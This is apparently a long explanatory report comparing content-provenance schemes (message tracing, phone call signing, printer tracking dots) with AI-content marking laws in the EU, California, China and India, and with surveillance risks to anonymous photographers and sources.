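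If Dev reports the message, his app sends the service the text and a key. That key opens the pointer to Carla's copy, which contains the key to the pointer before it, and so on back to Ana. Messages that nobody reports stay unreadable and untraceable. But a report also reveals that Ben and Carla passed the message on. Charlotte Peale, Saba Eskandarian and Dan Boneh removed this side effect in *Secure Complaint-Enabled Source-Tracking for Encrypted Messaging* (2021), in which a report reveals only the source.

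These schemes would prevent the service from searching everyone's messages to find out who first sent them, but they would allow a trace whether the reason for it was good or bad. If Ana sends evidence of corruption to a group of 200 people, a single hostile member can report it, and the trace works just as it would for a death threat. A designer could require ten reports before a trace succeeds, but a ministry could put ten officials in the group.

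The schemes also trace only messages sent with the app's own forwarding button. If Carla retypes the message or sends a screenshot, the chain starts again with her. A careful propagandist could avoid the system this way, and the police might question an ordinary user who had only retyped a rumour.

### What a phone company vouches for

American phone companies sign calls under a system called STIR/SHAKEN. Scammers used to fake, or "spoof", the number on the recipient's screen, for example to pose as a bank. Congress ordered the companies to sign calls, and the largest had to start by mid-2021.

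When Ana calls Ben, her phone company creates a small signed record with both numbers, the time, an identifier for tracing the call and one of three attestation levels. Ben's company receives the record before the conversation starts, checks the signature and can use the result to block or label the call. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, sets out the levels in *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026). The last column below comes from measurements of calls between carriers in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) by TransNexus, which sells call-signing software.

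| Level | Does the company know its customer? | Has it verified the customer's right to the number? | Share of calls that were robocalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, full | Yes | Yes | 1.6% |
| B, partial | Yes | No | 3.8% |
| C, gateway | Usually not, for example if the call comes from abroad | No | 7.8% |

An A attestation therefore shows that the caller has the right to use the number, not that the caller is honest. A fraudster who rents a number under his own name can properly get an A, just as a camera that signs its photos can validly sign a photo of a screen.

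Phone companies also sign calls at level A improperly. In 2024, voters received robocalls in which an AI-generated voice imitated President Biden. Lingo Telecom had signed 3,978 of these spoofed calls at level A, relying on its customer's assurance that the customer had a right to the numbers. According to an industry letter that the FCC cites, 48% of illegal calls carry an A. This is compatible with the low figure in the table because most calls are legitimate and A is the most common level, so a small share of all A-level calls can make up about half of the illegal ones.

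### The effect on unwanted calls

The signatures have had no obvious effect on the total number of robocalls. Americans received 52.5 billion in 2025, and the annual figure had stayed between about 50 and 55 billion for five years, according to Briefly's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*, which summarises an index by the call-blocking company YouMail. The count includes lawful calls such as payment reminders, so fraudulent calls could have fallen even though the total did not. It also cannot show how many more calls there would have been without signing.

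Complaint figures are more favourable. The law firm Orrick (2026) reports that complaints about illegal robocalls to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, remain well below their 2017 peak. But the FTC attributes the decline to its lawsuits against internet phone companies and suppliers of dialling software, and complaints peaked four years before the signing requirement.

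Part of the explanation is that many calls arrive without a signature. Only 54.8% of the calls that TransNexus measured in August 2026 had one, a record high. Older parts of the phone network cannot transmit the signed record. TNS, another supplier, found that 85% of calls between the largest companies were signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% among smaller ones. A missing signature is therefore weak evidence about a caller, though a company's blocking software may still count it against them.

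### Callers who withhold their number

Ana can still hide her number from Ben. Her phone company puts it in a part of the call data meant for other phone companies, with an instruction not to display it. *Why did my anonymous call fail?*, a support page from the carrier Bandwidth, says that STIR/SHAKEN requires such calls to contain a valid number and that Bandwidth's network may block those with the wrong format. The number stays inside the network because phone companies must be able to trace a call even if the recipient cannot see who made it, according to an older internet standard by the Network Working Group.

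A caller to a crisis line can be anonymous to the person who answers but not to her own phone company. This was true before call signing, but signatures make it harder to hide from phone companies by faking a number. Some people have good reasons to display a different number; the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* gives the example of a domestic violence shelter. The rules still allow this, but the shelter depends on its phone company to sign the call correctly.

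### From checking numbers to checking people

The reliability of an A-level attestation depends on how well the phone company knows its customer, and the FCC has begun to consider requiring more customer information. *Advanced Methods To Target and Eliminate Robocalls* (2025) proposed that phone companies deliver a verified caller name or other identity information with calls. An April 2026 draft, *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026), goes further. It asks whether companies should have to collect a name, physical address, government ID number and second phone number from every new or renewing customer, and keep these records for four years after the customer leaves.

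The commission argues that these records would deter some scammers and help the authorities find the rest. It also mentions drug deals, violent crime and human trafficking, and Fortune (2026) reports that the listed uses also include fraud and espionage. Privacy groups including EPIC (2026) urged the commission to reconsider. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) objects that the plan would end anonymous phone lines for people fleeing abuse and for journalists' sources. It calculates that about 2.6 million adult citizens have no government photo ID, and notes that AT&T lost the data of more than 70 million current and former customers in a breach disclosed in 2024.

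The plan was still a proposal when the groups filed their comments in July 2026. EFF wants every phone company to adopt STIR/SHAKEN and opposes only collecting identities. These positions are consistent, because a company could verify that Ana controls a prepaid number without knowing her name. But the signatures have helped make the case for collecting identities. In its draft, the FCC cites Lingo's false attestations as a failure to know the customer, and the remedy it considers would apply to everyone with a phone.

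### Yellow dots

Many colour laser printers cover each page with a pattern of yellow dots, each about a tenth of a millimetre wide. The dots are almost invisible on white paper but show up under blue light. Manufacturers introduced them to help governments trace counterfeit banknotes, and for years did not tell ordinary buyers about them.

Researchers at the Electronic Frontier Foundation decoded one Xerox version of the dot code in 2005, a grid of 15 columns and 8 rows. Most columns hold a number, written as dots next to the values 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The remaining row and column are used to detect reading errors. Dots at 16, 4 and 1 in the minutes column mean 21 minutes past the hour. Other columns contain the hour, date and printer's serial number. The dots don't include a name, but a sales record or office inventory can link the serial number to one, as with a camera that has its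 own certificate.

Few uses of these printer codes are documented. The US Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting, confirmed that it worked with manufacturers on them. In 2004 the Dutch press reported that police were using the codes to pursue a gang that forged train tickets, which is close to their original purpose of fighting counterfeiting.

In the best-known case, Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), sent a secret report on Russian election interference to The Intercept in 2017. The site published a scan that still showed the printer's tracking dots. Graham, who had checked the Brazile email, decoded them to get the print time, 6:20 on 9 May. According to the FBI's affidavit, the NSA saw from creases that the report had been printed, and found in its own logs that six people had printed it. Of the six, only Winner had been in email contact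 with The Intercept from her work computer. Many accounts wrongly conclude that the dots gave her away.

The dots could have confirmed this, though investigators may not have needed them. The case proves that an outsider can read the dots from a published scan. In 2018, researchers in Dresden released a program that hides the pattern by adding extra dots. A source with some technical skill can use it to protect herself, but most people who print letters have never heard of the problem.

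### How far the comparison with AI provenance goes

Each older scheme resembles a different part of AI provenance:

| Older scheme | Closest counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| DKIM | A Content Credential signed by a company | Lasting proof is an accident in email and the purpose of a credential |
| India's first-originator rule | A watermark with an account number | The rule looks for the first sender, the watermark for the account that generated the text |
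| STIR/SHAKEN | Google's check that a Pixel phone is genuine | Phone companies usually know who pays the bill; Google asks for no account |
| Printer dots | A camera with its own certificate, or one watermark key per customer | The dots are hidden; anyone can see a certificate |

Provenance signatures most resemble DKIM signatures on email when people don't notice them. Mail customers don't choose DKIM, and Pixel owners get a Content Credential on every JPEG. Someone who steals a folder of unpublished photos therefore also gets lasting evidence that they are real. Signing plain text by default would make Ana's drafts verifiable if they leaked, as Podesta's emails were.

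The surveillance concern is weakest for the marks in AI-written text. Each colour printer prints a different pattern of dots, but Anthropic says the mark in Claude's text cannot distinguish one user from another. A DKIM signature covers the sender's address as well as the message, while a shared watermark contains no address. The history of printers would become relevant if a company gave each customer a separate key. Outsiders discovered the dots only after about a decade of colour printing, and reading them took further work, which suggests that outsiders might not quickly notice a switch to separate keys.

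Call signing covered about half of all calls and signed many bad ones, and the regulator responded by considering more identification. Content Credentials have similar gaps, since most files have none and a valid one can accompany a staged picture. Closing those gaps doesn't have to involve asking photographers for ID, and an anonymous credential might confirm what matters without a name. But a government that wanted names could cite the gaps as a reason to require them.

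Green's remedy for email would not work well for news photography. If camera makers published their old keys, anyone could forge a signed photo from last year, and a court or historian could no longer rely on a real one. The remedy would suit material that its author never meant to publish. A writing program could sign Ana's drafts with keys that expire after a day, which gives a colleague enough time to check them, and use a lasting signature only when she releases the final text.

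## What do the laws require, and do they require identity?

The European Union, California, China and India all require companies to mark AI-generated content, and none of them requires the mark to contain the user's name. But California and China require the mark to include a number that a company could match to a customer's account, and other Chinese rules require AI services to verify their customers' identities. Whether a mark can be traced to a person depends on the company's records as well as the mark.

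An example shows how the laws differ. Ana photographs her family on a beach. She asks an online AI editor to replace the grey sky with a sunset and erase a stranger in the background. Then she posts the result on a social network under a made-up name.

| | European Union | California | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | AI companies; professional users for deepfakes and some text | AI companies, large platforms, sites that host AI models, camera makers | AI services, platforms, people who post AI content | Online services that let people make or share AI content |
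| What they must mark | Images, audio, video and text | Images, audio and video | Images, audio, video, text and virtual scenes | Realistic images, audio and video |
| What the hidden mark must contain | A sign of AI origin | Company, system and version, time and date, unique identifier, whether the AI created or altered the content | A sign of AI origin, company, content number | A unique identifier for the service's "computer resource" |
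| Must the mark identify the user? | No | No | No | No |
| Who can read it | The law does not say | Anyone, through a free tool | Anyone who opens the metadata; platforms must check it | The law does not say |
| Start date | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems | 2 August 2026; platforms in 2027, cameras in 2028 | 1 September 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

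Article 50 requires the company behind an AI system to mark the images, audio, video and text it generates, so that software can detect that they are artificial. The marking must be effective, robust, reliable and compatible with other systems, as far as technically feasible. The article does not require the marking to include a date, a number or any information about the user. A zero-bit watermark that is the same for every customer would fit this wording.

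The duty does not apply if the AI only assists with standard editing, or does not substantially alter the user's material or its meaning. If Ana had only brightened her photo, the company would not have to mark it. The sunset and the missing stranger change what the picture shows, so the company probably does have to mark it. The Act does not list exempt edits, and some cases are harder to judge, such as an AI that sharpens a blurred face by inventing some of the detail.

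Article 50 also applies to people and organisations that use AI professionally. They must tell viewers if a realistic picture, recording or video is a deepfake. They must also disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. Ana doesn't have these duties because her use is private, but a travel agency that put her sunset image in a brochure might have them.

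Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A Code of Practice drawn up by independent experts (Munch, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026) gives companies the practical details. The final text came out on 10 June 2026, and *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (European Commission, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Companies may therefore comply with Article 50 in another way, but the law firm Jones Day expects the Code to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice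 on Marking and Labelling AI-Generated*, 2026).

The preamble to the AI Act mentions several suitable techniques, including watermarks, metadata, cryptographic signatures, fingerprints and logs. They differ in what a company has to store. A company that uses a watermark can delete Ana's photo as soon as she has downloaded it, but one that uses fingerprints or logs keeps a record of every picture to recognise it later, and that record could include her account. The Act neither requires nor forbids linking the record to her account.

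### When a mark is personal data in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly, though it does not mention provenance. It lists identification numbers, location data and online identifiers among the things that can identify someone. A person counts as identifiable if anyone has a means of identifying them and is reasonably likely to use it.

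Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice suggest how this would work for marks. In *Breyer* (2016), the court held that a changing network address can be personal data for a website's operator if the operator has a legal way to obtain the subscriber's name, which only the internet provider holds. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), it held that coded data can be personal for an organisation that can decode them but not for a recipient who has no reasonable way to do so.

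On that reasoning, a watermark shared by every customer is not personal data by itself. A content number is personal data for the AI company if its log links the number to Ana's account, but perhaps not for a stranger who downloads the photo. The unique certificate of Mara's camera is personal data for a manufacturer with a warranty register, and probably also for the analyst who found the same certificate on her wedding photography page.

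Once a mark counts as personal data, the company needs a legal ground for using it, may not collect more than its purpose requires and must tell Ana what it holds about her if she asks. One such ground is a legal obligation, so the company can rely on Article 50 to justify marking her photo. It could hardly rely on Article 50 to add an account number, since the article requires only a sign of AI origin. For the account number, it would need another ground, such as a legitimate interest in preventing abuse, and would have to weigh that interest against her privacy.

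### California's hidden disclosure

California adopted its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, in 2024 and extended it to platforms and cameras with AB 853 in 2025. The Act took effect on 2 August 2026. On 30 September, two new laws rewrote much of it. SB 1000 changed AI companies' duties immediately, and AB 2713 changed platforms' duties from 2027.

The Act used to cover only AI systems with more than a million monthly users. It now covers any generative AI system that the public can use in California (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026). It applies to images, video and audio but not to text, so California does not require a mark like the one in Claude's writing.

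The text of SB 1000, hosted by the news organisation CalMatters (2026), requires the hidden disclosure to convey the company's name, the name and version of the AI system, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. The file can contain this information or link to a permanent web page that does. The disclosure must be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as that is technically feasible.

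Unlike the EU, California lists the minor edits that need no mark, including changes to brightness, contrast or colour, sharpening, resizing, cropping, converting the file to another format and removing noise. Ana could give her grey sky an orange tint without triggering the duty. The list does not include generating a new sunset or erasing a stranger.

The statute does not specify what the unique identifier must identify, so at least two designs seem to comply. A company could give each picture a random number and keep no record of who received it, in which case the number would show only that two files were copies of the same picture. Or it could store the number with the recipient's account, and anyone with access to its records could identify the recipient.

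### System data and personal data

The 2025 version of the Act separated two kinds of provenance data. *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), the copy in AGORA's archive of AI laws, defines system provenance data as data about the type of device or service, or about the content's authenticity, that cannot reasonably be associated with a particular user. Personal provenance data contain personal information, or unique details of a device or service that can reasonably be associated with a particular user. The model name "Pixel 10" is system data, while the serial number of Mara's camera is personal data.

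The free checking tool that each AI company had to offer could show only system provenance data. The original law also barred companies from keeping personal provenance data from files that people submitted, according to the copy in Orrick's *California AI Transparency Act and Amendment*.

The definition of personal provenance data excluded information inside a digital signature, which left a large gap. The Act defines a digital signature as a method that identifies "the user or entity" vouching for the signed information. A photographer's name in a certificate, or a camera's unique certificate, could therefore fall outside the protection.

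An analysis by the California State Assembly confirms that SB 1000 removed the term "personal provenance data". This also removed the exception for signatures. The checking tool may now show personal information it finds in a file only if the person concerned has expressly agreed. Before they agree, a notice must warn them that the information will become part of the file's permanent digital footprint and that nobody can retract it from copies already in circulation.

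"Personal information" has the same meaning here as in California's consumer privacy law, where it includes identifiers that can be used to recognise a person's device over time. A certificate unique to one camera might qualify, in which case the tool would have to hide it. But the rule binds only the AI company's own tool, so anyone can still read the certificate with other software.

SB 1000 also prohibits AI companies from collecting or keeping personal information about people who check files, or in the files they submit, beyond what is strictly necessary to comply with the Act. A reporter who submits a leaked picture therefore has more legal protection than a reader who looks up a lost credential in an online repository, because C2PA only recommends such limits for repositories.

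SB 1000 also bars companies from requiring more personal information for access to their AI systems than is strictly necessary to comply with the Act. This rule could matter even more for anonymity. Read literally, it would stop Ana's photo editor from demanding an email address or phone number, because the company can mark a picture without either. SB 1000 does not specify how the rule applies to paid subscriptions, which need billing details, and companies will probably argue for a narrower reading.

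### Platforms, messages and cameras

From 1 January 2027, AB 2713 applies to social networks, file-sharing services, search engines and mass messaging services with more than two million monthly users. They must detect provenance data in the content they distribute, tell users whether the data identify it as AI-generated or camera-made, and let users inspect the system provenance data. They may not knowingly strip system provenance data or digital signatures if keeping them is technically feasible. This could keep Content Credentials attached to online content for much longer.

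The same provision could expose Mara. Under the text, which CalMatters (2026) also hosts, platforms need not keep, display or offer for download any personal information. But this exception refers only to the duties to detect and display provenance data. The ban on stripping is in a separate paragraph. It covers any digital signature that follows a widely adopted standard and makes no exception for one that identifies a person.

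Suppose Mara uploads the demonstration photo with her camera's unique certificate. The platform can leave the certificate out of its label, but the ban seems to require the platform to keep it in the file, where the analyst with half a million pictures could find it. A court might read the two paragraphs together and let the platform remove the certificate. Mara can avoid the uncertainty by deleting the credential before she uploads the photo, because the ban applies to platforms, not users.

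A messaging service counts as a mass messaging platform if it lets people send content to more than 100 users at once. WhatsApp groups can be ten times that size. The definition begins with "public-facing", which may exclude private messengers, but the grammar is ambiguous. An encrypted service cannot read photos on its servers, so it cannot check them for credentials there. Its app could check a photo on the recipient's phone after decrypting it, without the company needing to see it.

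Starting in 2027, websites that offer AI models for download also may not knowingly distribute a model that doesn't add the required disclosures. This rule is meant to cover models that people run on their own computers, where no company sees the output.

Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders must give users the option of a hidden disclosure containing the manufacturer's name, the device's name and version, and the time and date. The disclosure must be on by default. These rules apply to devices first produced for sale in California from 1 January 2028, and manufacturers have to comply only as far as is technically feasible and in line with widely adopted standards.

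California requires fewer pieces of information from cameras than from AI systems. A camera must state its model, but not a unique identifier, serial number or location. The manufacturer decides whether a camera's photos can be linked to each other. A phone that uses a new certificate for every picture could comply, and so could a camera that uses one certificate for life.

Companies that break these rules face a penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately.

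### Federal pressure on California

The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, particularly those that require changes to an AI's output or compel disclosures. California's Act arguably does both. But the order does not invalidate any existing state law, as Loyola University Chicago's *Trump's Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws* points out.

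Congress could override the Act. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would replace state AI laws with federal rules, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that xAI is challenging a different California law in the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. That law requires companies to disclose what they used to train their models. The outcome could affect the Transparency Act, since both laws compel companies to disclose facts about their AI systems.

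If Congress did override California's law, the effect on marking might be limited. Companies that sell the same product in Europe would still have to mark its output, though not with California's time stamp and identifier. The experts who led the work on marking for the EU's Code said its rules were aligned with California's, in a statement quoted in the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*. (The statute gives the effective date as 2 August.)

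### China's content number

China had rules on hidden and visible marks before the others. Its 2022 provisions on "deep synthesis", the official term for AI-generated and AI-altered media, introduced both kinds, according to OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies then issued more detailed labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025 with a mandatory technical standard.

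The hidden label in the file's metadata states that the content is AI-generated and gives the provider's name and a content number, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *China released new measures for labelling AI-generated and synthetic content* (2025). The user's name is not among the listed items. But the standard, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, allows a provider to be an individual as well as an organisation. A student who offers a photo filter to the public could therefore have her own name in the metadata of every picture that other people make with it.

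The 2022 provisions require a service to put a hidden mark on content it generates or edits. Unlike California's law, they don't list exempt edits. Ana's editor would have to mark her sunset, and might also have to mark a simple brightness correction.

When Ana posts the photo, the social network must check its metadata. If it finds the hidden label, it adds a visible notice that the photo is AI-generated. If there is no label but the user reports that AI made the content, the platform labels it "possibly" AI-generated. If there is neither a label nor a report, but the platform finds other signs of AI, it labels the content "suspected". In all three cases the platform also adds its own metadata, which can include the platform's name and a content number, according to Inside Privacy's *China releases new labeling requirements for AI-generated content*.

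Ana's photo may then contain two numbers. If both companies keep records linking these numbers to accounts, the editor's number leads to the account that made the picture, and the platform's leads to the account that posted it. The platform can add its number even to a genuine photo that its software wrongly flags as AI-generated, so the number could appear on the work of a photographer who has never used AI.

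A user may ask for a picture without the visible label, though the hidden label stays in the file. The provider can agree if its user agreement explains the user's duties, but it must then keep logs for at least six months. Article 9 of the measures requires these logs to include information about the person who received the content. Someone who wants an image without the visible label, for a film poster, for example, is therefore more certain to leave a record than someone who accepts the label.

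### Real names in China

The labelling measures do not require real names, but related rules do. The first article of *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in AGORA's translation, lists the Cybersecurity Law as one of the measures' legal bases. That law requires companies to obtain users' real identities before providing services such as messaging or online publishing. The deep-synthesis provisions similarly require AI providers to verify users, for example with a mobile number or an identity card number, and forbid them to let unverified users publish. Because Chinese phone companies register SIM cards under real names, a mobile number is usually enough to find the person.

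Ana can still appear to other users of the social network under her made-up name, but the companies, and any authority that can demand their records, can learn who she is.

The measures also forbid people to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide labels. They do not define "maliciously", so Ana cannot be sure whether she may remove the content number to protect her privacy.

Large companies have complied. According to Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025), AI developers including DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and SenseTime, and platforms including Douyin and Xiaohongshu, introduced labels or detection tools. Zhipu's chatbot adds a disclaimer to text that users copy.

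### What India's identifier names

India's rules on "synthetically generated information" took effect on 20 February 2026, ten days after the government issued them, according to Nishith Desai Associates' *AI-Generated Content and Combating Deepfakes*. They are part of the same Information Technology Rules that contain the duty to trace a message's first sender. They cover images, audio and video that could pass for a real person or event, but not ordinary text.

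A service that lets people create or alter such content must add a visible or audible label. Where technically feasible, it must also embed permanent metadata or another provenance mechanism with a unique identifier. According to the law firm JSA's summary (2026), this identifier refers to the computer resource used to create or modify the content. Mondaq's *India's 2026 IT Rules on Synthetic Media* specifies that the resource belongs to the intermediary, meaning the online service.

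The difference matters if the editing program runs on Ana's own phone. Under JSA's wording, the computer resource might be her phone, and the number might identify it. Under Mondaq's, the resource would be the company's software. Indian law defines "computer resource" broadly enough to include software as well as machines, so a company could comply by putting the same number, identifying its editing program, in every customer's photos. The rules are unclear on whether each file needs its own number.

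Services also may not enable anyone to change, hide or remove the label or the metadata. A social network that strips metadata from every upload would risk breaking this rule when a photo is synthetic. A messaging app that strips metadata only to remove its users' GPS positions would run the same risk, unless it can tell location data apart from the metadata the rule protects.

Platforms with more than five million users in India must ask people whether an upload is synthetic and check the answer by technical means. Ana would have to decide whether her sunset counts. Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI-generated content* reports that routine editing in good faith is exempt if it does not produce a false or misleading record. The government's guidance also exempts subtitles, translations and the removal of echo, according to ThePrint. Ana acted in good faith, but her photo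 now shows weather that did not occur and leaves out a person who was there. The editor's software cannot detect her intentions, so a cautious company would mark the picture anyway.

The Indian rules address identity separately from the mark. Companies that offer tools for synthetic media must warn users that if a user breaks the rules, the company may disclose that user's identity to a victim who complains, where the law permits. The older parts of the Information Technology Rules require a service to keep a user's registration details for 180 days after she closes her account. The service must also hand over the information it has within 72 hours if an authorised agency orders it to help identify somebody or investigate an offence.

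### From the photo to Ana

Suppose Ana's photo spreads to other websites and an investigator wants to know who made it. The social network where she first posted it could help, but the investigator has only a copy and does not know where it first appeared.

In the EU, he may learn from the mark only that an AI was involved. If the company uses its own watermark, he also learns which company to ask. Article 50 does not require that company to keep any information about Ana, so the search could end there, but it could succeed if the company keeps logs for other reasons.

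California's mark includes the company, the system, the time and the identifier. Even if the company never recorded which identifier went to whom, the time might be enough to identify the user. A service that produces a million pictures a day makes about 12 per second. If its logs show when each account exported a picture, a time stamp accurate to the second would leave about a dozen candidates. The Act does not specify how exact the time must be. A company could protect its users by rounding it to the hour, which would leave about 42,000 pictures, but a regulator might not accept that as the "time".

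In India, the identifier could lead him to the editing service. If that service has Ana's registration details, an authorised agency can demand them. But the rules on synthetic media do not themselves require the service to collect her name or record which user made which file, so a service without accounts might have little to hand over.

China's rules come closest to guaranteeing that content can be traced to Ana. The hidden label gives the provider and the content number, and the provider must already have verified her identity. The provider would also need a record of which account received which number. The labelling measures expressly require such logs only for pictures without a visible label, but the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months.

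The EU therefore requires only a mark. In China, the mark can be combined with verified accounts to trace a person, even though the label doesn't contain the user's name. California and India require data that could help trace a person, but leave it largely to companies whether their records link that data to someone. California restricts what companies may ask of users and what the checking tool may show, while India's rules put more emphasis on finding the user afterwards.

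These legal differences may not show up in the files. If an image company cannot limit its marks to one region, as Anthropic cannot with text, it might put California's time stamp and identifier into every picture, including those made by European users, whose law requires neither.

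## How could provenance records be used for surveillance?

A government, a company or a private enemy could use provenance records to identify the person behind an anonymous file, work out where a photographer has been, or find out who has looked at a leaked picture. *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, published by the human-rights group WITNESS in July 2026, uses fictional cases to show how this might happen. Some rely on techniques that already work with other kinds of data, while others would require a careless software maker or a new law.

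### WITNESS's scenarios and C2PA's ratings

WITNESS wrote seven scenarios in which someone uses the C2PA system against its users. Around thirty experts reviewed the work, according to *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026), WITNESS's account of the launch in Geneva. WITNESS expects the harm to come from governments that misuse regulation, capture of the system's architecture, or companies that implement the standard badly. A companion research paper contains the technical analysis, according to WITNESS's *Trustworthy by Design*.

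In most of the scenarios, a reporter, filmmaker or activist tries to stay anonymous and fails. *When AI Transparency Tools Might Endanger Human Rights* (Phillips, 2026) also mentions a different kind of scenario, in which a government keeps someone out of a job verifying online content because of their views.

A scenario can show that a chain of events is possible, but not how likely it is. C2PA has tried to estimate that in its harms model, a list of ways in which the standard could hurt people. C2PA adapted methods from Microsoft and from BSR, a consultancy on responsible business. A task force looked for similar harms from existing technologies, consulted specialists and communities at risk, and then rated each harm. C2PA (2024) gives these ratings for the harms closest to surveillance:

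| Possible harm | Severity | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| People disclose private information in a credential by accident, or others combine it with more data | High | High |
| Authorities aggregate the data to target people or groups | High | Moderate |
| Someone searches for all content from one area | High | Moderate |
| Companies track who views a file's remote data | Moderate | High |
| Laws force journalists to identify themselves | High | Moderate |
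| Authorities use repositories to enforce restrictive speech laws | High | Low to moderate |
| People dismiss genuine media because it has no credential | High | High |
| People have to use the system to sell their work or rank well online | Moderate | Moderate |

These ratings are informed guesses. C2PA lists the last harm again under social inequality, in almost the same words, and rates it high on both counts there. The ratings are also not independent of WITNESS's report, because WITNESS co-chaired the task force (WITNESS, 2022). Most of the examples in C2PA's table come from other technologies, such as data from the dating app Grindr that revealed who used it. None describes a real person exposed by a Content Credential.

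### A name on an anonymous clip

Masnick's Techdirt article *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) quotes a scenario in which a filmmaker's production software, by default, uses an identity assertion to add the account details she entered at installation to every file she exports. She could turn this off, but the option is in an advanced settings panel that she has never opened, and only someone familiar with C2PA's specifications would understand its description.

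Months later she films a confrontation between managers and workers who are organising without official recognition. She decides to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom organisation abroad. She does not know to check the credential before exporting the clip, so the file she sends includes her name.

For the clip to expose the filmmaker's name, the software must support identity assertions and switch them on without asking, the metadata must survive as the clip is passed along, and somebody hostile must get the original file. The press freedom organisation is on the filmmaker's side. If its staff notice the name and export a clean copy before publishing, the managers will not learn it from the file, but if the staff publish the clip as it arrived, anyone can read the name.

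The scenario is hypothetical, although developers already have the code for attaching names, and at least one product has added identity information to files. To test whether a particular program does this by default, a reviewer can install it under an invented name, export a file and read the credential.

The software company would have protected the filmmaker if it had followed C2PA's guidance. In its list of mitigations, C2PA (2024) recommends that a program show people the information it has gathered and get their consent before writing the record. The list also covers an AI tool that makes people sign in with personal details and copies those details into the credential of everything they generate.

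### A profile from many files

A single photo with a city and a date may reveal very little about the photographer, but WITNESS is concerned about what someone could learn from a hundred of them. In one of its examples, a state copies the records in a repository and uses them to map an activist photographer's movements over several months, which it could do even if no single file were sensitive.

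Suppose Mara publishes photos under a pseudonym, and each photo's provenance record includes the place and hour it was taken. An investigator has location records for two million phones. If each photo's place and time match one phone in 50, the first photo leaves 40,000 phones. A second photo, from another city, leaves 800, and a third leaves 16. After a fourth, fewer than one phone would be expected to match by chance, and Mara's phone matches all four. Because people travel together and share neighbourhoods, the investigator would usually need more than four photos, but a busy photographer publishes many more than that.

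The Committee to Protect Journalists' *How mass surveillance from online advertising puts journalists at risk* (2026) describes how Nicolas Baudoux of the Belgian newspaper L'Echo used phone location data to see where a colleague had been. The data was a free sample from an American broker, covered two weeks of 2025, and did not involve provenance signatures. Content Credentials would give an investigator more places and times to compare with such data, if the photographer left those details in.

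In WITNESS's most elaborate scenario, which doesn't depend on location data in the file, a human-rights organisation films evidence of war crimes and removes its name from the credential to protect its staff. The credential still shows which tool signed the footage. The organisation uses the same tool to sign videos that it publishes under its own name in safer countries. A hostile state uses a service that indexes credentials to find everything signed with this tool, and sees the organisation's name on dozens of the results. The state already knows that the organisation has people in the conflict zone, so it can link them to the footage.

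How easily a state can trace a provenance record to a person depends on the size of the anonymity set, the group of people who could have produced it. If 30 organisations use the tool and two of them have staff in the area, the state has two suspects, but if a million people there use it, the match is almost useless. A small group that builds its own privacy-friendly camera app may therefore make its members easier to identify than if they used ordinary phones. Wider adoption would make them harder to identify, but it would also give indexing services more records to collect.

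The World Privacy Forum found few outside repositories of provenance data in 2025, so profiling people through their credentials remains hypothetical. But C2PA expects newsrooms to want searches across provenance data, and it calls search by area a "significant concern" for that reason. An editor could use such a search to find every video from one square on the night of a demonstration, and the police could use it to find the people who filmed there.

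Photographers also cannot know who will search the records later. C2PA cites journalists and human rights defenders in Afghanistan who removed pictures of themselves and personal details from the internet. If someone deletes personal details from their copy of a photo, a repository that kept the earlier credential could restore them.

### Records of who signs and who checks

Services that help sign a file can keep their own records. The trusted time stamp in Mara's photo, for example, has a serial number. If the time-stamp authority keeps logs, the same number may appear there beside the network address the request came from. If the photo appears online a year later without a name, anyone who can search the log can look up the number, find the address and ask the internet provider whose it was.

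Fetching or looking up a credential also leaves a record of the reader. In a leak investigation, the earliest records matter most, because before a newspaper publishes a leaked photo, the only people who check its credential may be the source, the reporter and her editor.

An investigator could use server logs to find a source through a Content Credential only if the program handling the credential goes online, the server's operator keeps the log and the investigator can get it. Servers routinely record requests, so the first steps need no new technology. This use of logs is hypothetical, but C2PA considers the tracking of viewers likely and compares it to the hidden images in marketing emails.

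WITNESS complains that the specifications contain no consent mechanism, no opt-out and no duty to tell people when software fetches remote data. C2PA replies that it prefers information embedded in the file and designed the system to avoid remote fetches during normal playback. Both can be right, because a standard can reduce the number of connections without requiring notice of the rest. Software makers could solve much of the problem by asking users before a program connects. In Europe, the GDPR also applies to logs of identifiable readers, regardless of what C2PA's specification omits.

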